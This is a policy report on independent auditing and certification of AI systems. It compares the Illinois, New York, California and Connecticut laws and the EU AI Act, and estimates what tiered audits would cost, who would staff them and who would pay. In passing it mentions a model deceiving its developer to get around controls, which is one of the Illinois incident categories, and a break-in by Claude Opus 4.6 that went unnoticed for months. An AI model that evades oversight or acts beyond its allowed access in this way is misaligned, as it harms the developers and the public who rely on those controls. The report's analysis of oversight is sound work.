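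| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, technical documents, monitoring data, incident reports | Usually the provider itself | The Act and supporting technical standards |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents; for the most capable models, also evaluations and incident records | The European Commission | The Act, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |

The duties in the Illinois and New York laws and California's SB 53 overlap heavily. According to law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

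All three also concentrate on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They would not cover an AI tutor that fails to teach children anything.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

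The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor then signs the report to certify the results.

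This comes close to certification, but the developer writes much of the standard, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the framework has to describe. An auditor can check a numerical promise by repeating some of the tests, but will find it much harder to show that a developer broke a vague one. A developer might therefore pass more easily by promising less.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the law, warned in a Capitol News Illinois story that a developer could do everything in its own framework and still release something risky. He called the law a huge step forward but wants outsiders to judge the risk itself.

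The Act lets auditors see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies may later struggle to show a reviewer the evidence behind a conclusion.

The rules on keeping records are much more limited. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, and must keep anything it redacts from published documents for five years. The Act sets no minimum period for keeping logs, test transcripts or minutes. A developer could therefore delete its logs after 30 days and have only the latest month's to show an annual auditor, unless its own framework requires it to keep them longer.

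The audit does not directly cover incident reporting, because a different section of the Act governs it, but the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, so the 72 hours do not start if the incident appears only in a log that nobody has read.

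The definition is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic overlooked for about seven months would probably count only if it fitted the fourth category.

The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days after the developer receives it. The state is also entitled to only a redacted copy. An earlier California bill would have given the attorney general the full report, according to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation.

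### The dispute over standards and auditors

*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that without national standards or certifications, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that lawmakers had researched whether anyone could do the work and had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary capabilities.

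Didech's answer is about whether there are enough auditors, but TechNet's complaint is mainly about what they should measure. Even with enough capable auditors, their conclusions could differ if nobody told them how good a safeguard has to be. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can guide how auditors gather evidence and remain independent, but they don't settle whether a test for biological risk was hard enough.

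It is uncertain whether enough firms will be qualified to do the audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to significantly limit the number of qualified firms in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor now.

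The objection is much weaker for some parts of the audit than for others. An auditor needs little judgement to check whether a developer published its report before releasing a model, or whether a committee approved the release when the framework required it. Deciding whether a departure from the framework was "material" takes more judgement. Financial auditors make such decisions all the time, but they were inconsistent in the first year of Section 404.

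Illinois can therefore probably get its audits in 2028, but readers may not be able to compare different developers' results. Each report must explain the auditor's method and the kind of information the auditor examined, so readers might be able to see why two auditors disagreed if the redactions leave enough detail.

Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was in progress. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay gives people time to build the auditing expertise the law will need. This suggests that legislators expected the expertise to develop within about 18 months, although the law does little to develop it.

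Many developers evidently found the audit acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0. But a company that supports an audit against its own framework may still oppose one against a stricter common standard.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July that would have federally licensed verifiers assess the largest frontier developers every six months. It would also ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop evaluation frameworks and standards (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

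### New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a system card that contains the required information can serve as this report. Illinois has the same rule. Both states therefore let developers meet the reporting requirement with a type of document that the leading ones already publish.

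A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules. Its rules could eventually set more specific criteria than Illinois has, even if New York's law does not require audits. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Latham & Watkins found no audit requirement in the law, and MultiState says audit requirements were dropped from both New York's law and California's.

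California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours in the other two states. Its history shows how politics can decide whether an audit requirement becomes law. A 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required annual audits from 2026, and an early version of SB 53 postponed them until 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis lists the removal of the audits among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The removal is therefore poor evidence that legislators thought audits were technically impossible.

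In September 2026, California began to regulate AI auditors. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state. These audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, and each report must state the audit's limitations.

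These rules address several of the failures in accounting and SOC 2 audits. If someone suspects in 2033 that an auditor copied its conclusions from one client to the next, the files from 2029 should still exist. But the ten-year rule applies only to the auditor's files, so it won't preserve a log that the developer deleted before the auditor arrived.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier in which an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use (law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state has to consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for choosing IVOs, but it doesn't have to write a common test for AI systems. Two competent, independent IVOs could therefore define a refusal differently.

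The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysis describes an earlier version that included audits against an "advanced safety standard" and a state commission on AI standards and safety, neither of which is in the final law.

No company has to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive to do so is that an audit under a standard identified by the state is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO's approval would therefore be a private opinion from a recognised expert, not a state certificate.

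California may soon go further. An executive order in September moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The new deadline for key work on the auditor registry is 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November, a panel of four experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

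The panel also wants California to license IVOs and shorten the reporting deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state might also assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose them. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Legislators have yet to turn the panel's recommendations into bills.

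### Connecticut's experiment with outcomes

Connecticut's pilot is the only one of these state schemes that explicitly requires verifiers to propose metrics for beneficial outcomes. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026, HB 5222), the state will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) from October 2027. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk, and propose measurable targets. It must also propose metrics to show whether keeping to that level produces beneficial outcomes, and explain where the data will come from.

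This is much closer to outcome evidence than anything in the Illinois audit. For example, an IVO that verifies AI tutors could require that no more than 1% of pupils receive harmful advice in a school year, and that pupils with the tutor learn at least as much as similar pupils without it. Someone would have to collect the learning data in schools.

A second IVO could allow a tutor to give harmful advice to 3% of pupils and could measure learning with a different test. Connecticut might approve both schemes. The state may then find out which measures work, but parents could not reliably compare tutors verified by different IVOs unless the IVOs had agreed on a method.

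The pilot handles changes better than an annual audit would. An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment setting, or intended use, and must suspend the verification if necessary. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the scheme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the scheme's methods. This gives verifiers a reason to care about what happens after they issue a favourable opinion.

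Companies will take part voluntarily. The consumer protection department must run the pilot within its available budget and evaluate it by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after it starts. That may be long enough to find out whether companies are interested, but it is a short time for learning whether verification prevented any harm.

### Logs and incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more of the underlying records. A "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must automatically log events while it runs. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documents for ten years, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

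These duties would give a certifier much of the evidence that Illinois law lets developers delete. However, most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to check their own compliance and issue a declaration instead of getting a certificate. The exception is products in categories that require an outside assessor.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting technical standards were late. This supports TechNet's general concern, since it is hard to require compliance with an unfinished standard.

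Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and track serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. They may go without outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The drafters evidently thought evaluators might be scarce.

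The AI Act also helps when evidence is split between two organisations. Kalkar and colleagues note that it requires providers of general-purpose models to share information with companies that build the models into their own systems. They want laws to go further and require developers to give relevant information to an IVO evaluating a deployed system.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete information in time, which hampered later audits. An insurer that uses another company's model could fail an audit for the same reason, even if it kept perfect records of its own.

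Kalkar and colleagues also think current laws pay too much attention to catastrophic risks at frontier developers and too little to everyday harm at the organisations using AI. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from a wider market for it. But their description fits the laws. A hospital, for example, would learn very little from the Illinois audit about whether a chatbot is safe for its patients. They suggest that each finding should apply only to a stated version, use and setting, and that "insufficient evidence" should be an accepted result. Accepting that result would stop a company from avoiding a bad one by withholding its records.

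### Certificates that companies can already get

Companies can already be certified, without new laws, under ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. An accredited certifier checks whether the organisation has a system for doing this and uses it. The evidence is mostly policies, meeting minutes and records of reviews, so certifying governance is already feasible.

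A certificate under this management standard does not show that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, but it still overlooked the break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The certificate may have been accurate, because a company can meet the standard and still miss a serious event. But customers would have been wrong to take it as proof that somebody was reading every test log.

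IEEE CertifAIEd examines the product more closely, assessing an AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It provides less evidence of the system's impact, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues' rating reflects. For example, an assessment might find that a hiring tool treats groups of applicants similarly, even though the tool is bad at identifying people who would do the job well.

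AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests, such as whether an attacker can make the agent leak data. This is more useful to a buyer of the insurer's claims agent than a review of policies alone. But it wouldn't establish that the agent settles claims fairly unless somebody also examined what happened to the customers.

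Under SB 813, California would have to accept existing reports and audits where they meet the bill's requirements and accepting them is practical. According to Mondaq's commentary, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 might qualify, but a company would first have to work out what they don't cover. Reusing earlier audits could reduce the cost of checking governance, but it would add no evidence about dangerous capabilities if those audits never tested for them.

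### Commitments and standards in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised access that no US state yet requires. Both committed to embedded assessments in September, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. These commitments go well beyond an audit of published frameworks, but only two companies have made them, and those companies still control the terms. Disagreements have already begun over what evaluators may publish.

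More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking for common standards for their profession. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its safety staff. If two groups examined the same records independently, a certifier could finally measure how often they agree.

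Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, but developing the tests is harder. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found most better prepared in laws and institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. At the launch of a new AI evaluation group in New York, state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, urged countries and developers to create standards committees.

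Legal duties could also make audits shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to satisfy the law. The Illinois audit will be an early test. If developers respond by making their frameworks vaguer, the audits will become easier to pass and less useful to readers.

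## What tiered certification would cost and who would pay

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiers so that the cost rises with a company's ambition, but nobody has run such a scheme for frontier AI. Any estimate has to combine forecasts of audit costs, the prices of simpler certificates, and the resources a few assessments used in 2026.

### The parts of the bill

The assessor's fee is only part of what a company spends to get certified. The table uses the insurer's claims-handling agent as an example.

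| Part | Example | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing evidence | Writing down who approves large payments and collecting proof that they did | Mostly in the first year |
| Building new instruments | A log that records why the agent rejected a claim | Once, plus maintenance |
| The assessor's work | Interviews, sampling payments, repeating tests | At each audit, with new tests for each major release |
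| Computing | Running 10,000 simulated conversations | At each round of tests |
| Fixing faults | Stopping the agent from splitting one large payment into three | Whenever the assessor finds a fault |
| Renewal | Checking new records and recent changes | Usually every year, or after a material change |

How often a cost recurs depends on how quickly the thing being examined changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest changes automatically. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A developer on that schedule might need one governance review and six rounds of model tests a year.

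For simple certificates, companies often spend more on preparing than on the certifier. According to CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost*, most small and medium-sized organisations spend $15,000–$60,000 in total on their first certificate for AI management. The certifier's fee is typically $5,000–$25,000, depending on the organisation's size and the certificate's scope. The rest goes on finding gaps in compliance, writing documents and running internal audits.

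New instruments can require more legal work than engineering. In July and August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the test questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the weights and questions were placed in protected hardware that ran only after both sides had approved the code. Based on earlier measurements of the chips, this protection adds less than 5% to the computing required. The main expense was legal agreements and code review.

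Later tests could reuse some of that work, so a second evaluation should cost less than the first. But the model fitted on a single chip, and the parties couldn't inspect all the code. Nobody knows yet what the same method would cost for a flagship model.

The assessor's invoice doesn't include the cost of fixing faults, which is hard to budget for before any have been found, or the cost of delay. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that by 10%, each week of waiting costs it almost $1 million in sales. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine models during training, and MINT Research notes that this kind of assessment would not hold up a release.

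### Estimates and current prices

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of each AI Assurance Level "with very high uncertainty". They thought an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These figures are forecasts, and nobody can yet fully carry out audits at the two highest levels.

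Computing could take a large share of such a budget. In its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR used about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models through its API. That amount is within the estimate for a complete AAL-1 audit, even without the three investigators' time. But the credits may have cost OpenAI less than their face value, and the investigation involved reading more than a thousand very long transcripts, which most audits would not. Some nonprofits now raise money for computing separately. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $600,000 for this purpose in July 2026.

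Companies already pay for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, so its prices are less speculative. They still vary widely, and most published figures come from firms that sell certification services. ISMS.online puts the UK cost at £8,000 to more than £50,000, typically including £2,000–£6,000 for the auditor's initial review of documents. CertPro estimates $80,000–$200,000 or more for large companies with complex AI operations.

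Even the top of that range is usually below the price of an AAL-1 audit, which includes tests of the model. The price of the cheaper certificate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of certifying a frontier model.

### An illustrative set of tiers

The three tiers below are an illustrative synthesis of these prices and the proposal by Papakonstantinou and colleagues. No existing scheme uses them.

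| | Base tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Existing policies, test results, logs and incident records | The same records, plus repeated tests and sampled logs | All of that, plus studies of effects on users and continuous checks for changes |
| What the certificate could state | The developer ran named tests and kept and reviewed its logs | Repeated tests gave similar results, and the sampled logs matched the developer's account | Users benefited by a stated amount, and the system has not materially changed since |
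| Nearest price for a frontier developer | AAL-1: $300,000–$600,000 | AAL-2: $1 million or more | AAL-3 or AAL-4: several million dollars a year, plus the outcome studies |
| Main new expense | Documentation | Assessors' time and computing | Monitoring systems and outcome studies |
| Renewal | Every year, with new test records for each release | Every year, with repeated tests for each major release | Continuous |

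The prices match the tiers only loosely. An AAL-1 auditor runs some new tests, which the base tier wouldn't strictly require, so a deployer seeking a base-tier certificate would probably pay closer to the price of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, is already close to a middle tier for deployers. Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited to assess companies against it, says that the auditor reviews the code, settings and logs of the system in use, and that the technical tests involve thousands of hostile prompts. The standard's owner updates it every quarter, so a company may have to meet new requirements even if its agent hasn't changed.

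The top tier is the hardest to price because the AAL estimates do not include outcome studies. An AAL-3 auditor could establish that an AI tutor had not changed and still not know whether pupils benefited. Suppose a trial follows 4,000 pupils, half of whom use the tutor, and spends $150 per pupil on tests and data collection. The trial would cost $600,000, not including the researchers' pay.

The trial would also take a ten-month school year, during which a developer on a two-month schedule would release about five models. The tutoring company would have to keep using an old model until the trial ended, or accept that the results applied to a tutor it no longer sold. The company might avoid repeating the trial for every release if an assessor could show that the new model explained algebra in much the same way. That would require a good test of explanations, which someone would have to develop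 first.

### The burden on large and small firms

A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the Illinois audit, would spend $1.2–2.4 million a year on four AAL-1 audits, or 0.24–0.48% of its revenue. Auditing six releases would raise that to $1.8–3.6 million, or 0.36–0.72%. A firm with $5 million in revenue would spend 6–12% of it on a single audit.

| Certificate or audit | Cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 million revenue |
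|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, small or medium-sized firm | $15,000–$60,000 | – | 0.3–1.2% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, large firm | $80,000–$200,000 or more | 0.016–0.04% or more | – |
| One AAL-1 audit | $300,000–$600,000 | 0.06–0.12% | 6–12% |
| Four AAL-1 audits | $1.2–2.4 million | 0.24–0.48% | 24–48% |
| One AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more | 20% or more |

The AAL figures cover the audit itself but leave out most of what the company would spend on preparation and repairs. Even if the full cost were several times higher, a large developer could probably afford it, since the largest AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects.

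Tiered certification is a problem for small firms because the tiers do not match the cost to a company's size. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon a product if they could not manage even a low-level audit. A requirement that is minor for a large company can be a serious burden for a small one, as with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on accounting controls.

A firm could recover some of the cost of certification if the certificate helped it attract customers or investors. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. 73% of them agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might value an outside opinion. But the survey measured beliefs, so it does not show that certified companies raise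 more money.

### Reuse, automation and cheaper routes

A company that already holds other certificates can reuse much of its paperwork. A consultant quoted in CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes an Australian healthcare company that added ISO/IEC 42001 to two existing certificates for $35,000. The consultant says a similar company starting from nothing would have spent $70,000–$90,000. This is one anecdote from someone who sells the service, but reuse is a plausible explanation for the saving because the standards share many requirements for managing an organisation.

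A company can also certify one system instead of all its work with AI. CertBetter mentions a manufacturer that paid $18,000 for an audit covering only a system that predicts when machines need maintenance. The certificate would be accurate as long as the company did not use it to advertise its other AI products.

Compliance software is another way to save money. AuditXYZ's *Cheapest Way to Get ISO 42001 Certified (2026)* estimates that certification costs $12,000–$35,000 for a company that uses such software and hires an auditor, and $35,000–$90,000 for one that also hires a consultant. But it prices the audit alone at $12,000–$30,000, so the lowest total leaves nothing for the software. The allegations against Delve are a reason to check that a cheap platform helps staff collect evidence and does not fabricate it.

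The largest savings may come from sharing one audit among many customers. If 1,000 companies build products on the same model, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost $1,000 per company. The insurer could use the audit's findings about the model's safeguards instead of repeating the tests, but it would still need its own evidence about how the agent handles claims.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest reserving outside verification for uses that carry serious risks. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants might need an independent verifier, while one that uses the same model to draft emails might not. This would spare many small firms the expense without lowering the standard for firms with riskier uses.

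Automation could make each test cheaper without reducing the total cost. Brundage and colleagues expect some savings from automated procedures and from spreading the cost of new infrastructure over many audits. But they say auditors may respond to growing risks by using more computing power, which could cancel out the savings. METR's investigation is an early example of automated work with high computing costs.

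### How many assessors there are

Brundage and colleagues estimate from public information about the main organisations that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI at the start of 2026. METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding.

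That may be enough for the lower levels. Suppose nine developers each release six models a year, and each AAL-1 audit takes four people six weeks. The 54 audits would occupy about 28 full-time assessors. One AAL-2 audit per developer, taking ten people six months, would require about 50 more. The staffing figures are guesses, but the result is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' judgement that broad coverage at the lower levels is likely achievable.

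The available staff are less interchangeable than this calculation assumes. A specialist in biological risks can't necessarily examine a company's computer security, and government institutes choose their own priorities. Confidentiality also limits how assessors can share work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to its own staff's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. If METR had to provide a separate team of six for each of five developers, it would need 30 people for this work alone.

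Certifying deployers would require far more people. If 5,000 deployers each wanted a middle-tier certificate that took three assessors four weeks, the work would occupy about 1,300 people full-time for a year. Large accounting and consulting firms would have to supply many of them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, to work on audits part-time.

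Funding for the specialist groups has grown quickly. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

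Donations don't immediately produce experienced assessors, though METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new hires from leading PhD programmes and other backgrounds. Assessors must also spend money protecting any developer secrets they hold. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information in either case.

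### Developers that pay their own assessors

Companies usually pay for their own certificates, and frontier developers could do the same. NPR reported that in September 2026, executives of six AI and chip companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that how to fund these evaluators remained an open question.

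Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

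Clubic reports that Anthropic's rules bar its embedded assessors from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture is a large company with many other clients, so it probably does not depend on the evaluation fee. But it could worry that a critical report would damage the rest of its business with Anthropic.

Competition between assessors could make this conflict worse. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government approval of the agencies did not protect investors from bad ratings.

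A rating agency that turned down business lost revenue immediately, while penalties for careless ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. Scholl expects AI auditors to face similar incentives to do the minimum quickly and cheaply. Customers might not prevent this, because some would prefer a product with fewer restrictions, and other people would bear some of the harm it caused.

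Assessors could limit how much they earn from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often regard 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a warning sign. A certifier that earned $1 million from each of three frontier developers would need total fees of about $6.7 million to keep each developer's share below 15%. It could earn the remaining $3.7 million by certifying deployers, but a certifier that works only on frontier models would struggle to meet the limit.

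A stronger safeguard is to have developers pay for the review but not choose the reviewer. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, suggested this after a reader asked who had paid for the Gemini pilot. MINT Research quotes him as saying that AVERI had taken no compensation. There is a precedent in British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm and appoint the reviewer, while the firm pays.

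Scholl argues that assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but would also remove the competition that is supposed to encourage auditors to improve their methods. This is a serious objection for schemes that rely on a market of competing auditors, though it would matter less if someone other than the developer rewarded auditors for good work.

### A pooled levy

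A common fund could pay assessors and choose them on quality. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Its estimate is about $10–50 million, based on annual capital spending of $19–100 billion at the top companies. At the January 2026 estimates, $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 AAL-1 audits or up to ten AAL-2 audits.

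The levy would grow as companies invested more. But a developer that rented computing power instead of buying chips might pay little, and a deployer that built no AI infrastructure would pay nothing. Charging a fee for each assessment would be fairer in these cases.

Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory fund. Fees would depend on the amount and complexity of the work, with a sliding scale for different firms. An independent administrator would collect the money and select the assessors. Assessors applying for the work would submit a plan for each evaluation, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met its technical requirements. It would also consider the quality of each assessor's earlier work. The chosen assessor would be paid for reaching agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

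This design answers part of Scholl's objection, because assessors would still compete, but for the fund's approval instead of the developer's. It works only if the administrator can recognise good work, which is difficult while experts disagree about methods. The administrator and several of the bodies that would support it do not exist yet.

The fund would set aside money for repeating doubtful assessments, investigating incidents, and developing methods that everyone could use. A single developer has little reason to pay for these things, because its competitors would benefit too. The money could also cover computing. METR and AVERI refuse cash from frontier developers but accept free use of the developers' models, so a large investigation may still depend on how much free use a developer allows.

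American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, but the regulator still decides which products to approve. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board is legally separate from Meta but still relies on it to add money.

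A levy could give assessors secure funding, but it would not give them access to evidence. They also need developers' staff to feel able to answer their questions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

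### Public money, donations and insurers

Governments could pay for assessments themselves, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute. This removes the developer's control over fees, but the institute must compete with other public services for money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far fewer resources than the UK institute. The charity Founders Pledge says the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards on some risks, and describes grants of $500,000 and $200,000 to nonprofits whose work would help.

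Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know the most about them. Limits on public-sector pay can also make it hard for governments to recruit experts whom AI companies want to hire. But a government may need to pay for checks that no company would request, such as a study of harm across several competing products.

Donors have so far funded much of the independent work. METR accepts no money from AI companies and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Critics still question its independence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's technology adviser, has criticised its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some of its donors are also linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI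 risk. Donations can pay for a few important investigations, but they are unlikely to cover annual certificates for thousands of companies.

Brundage and colleagues consider insurers promising funders because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has little reason to investigate harm that its policy does not cover, and it can have conflicts of interest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that the company behind AIUC-1 writes the standard, accredits the auditors and has an insurance business that uses the standard to price risk.

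The best payment model may therefore differ by tier. Deployers seeking a base-tier certificate could hire their own assessors, since a certifier with hundreds of clients depends little on any one of them. A frontier developer at the middle tier could pay a fee while someone else chose the assessor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company being assessed already has to provide the money.

It may be reasonable to use public money to help pay for outcome studies, because schools and competing developers could all learn from a good trial of an AI tutor. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US government and vehicle manufacturers, and keeps its reviewers separate from its sponsors. A similar institute could pay for the trial and publish the results even if they showed that the tutor did not help.
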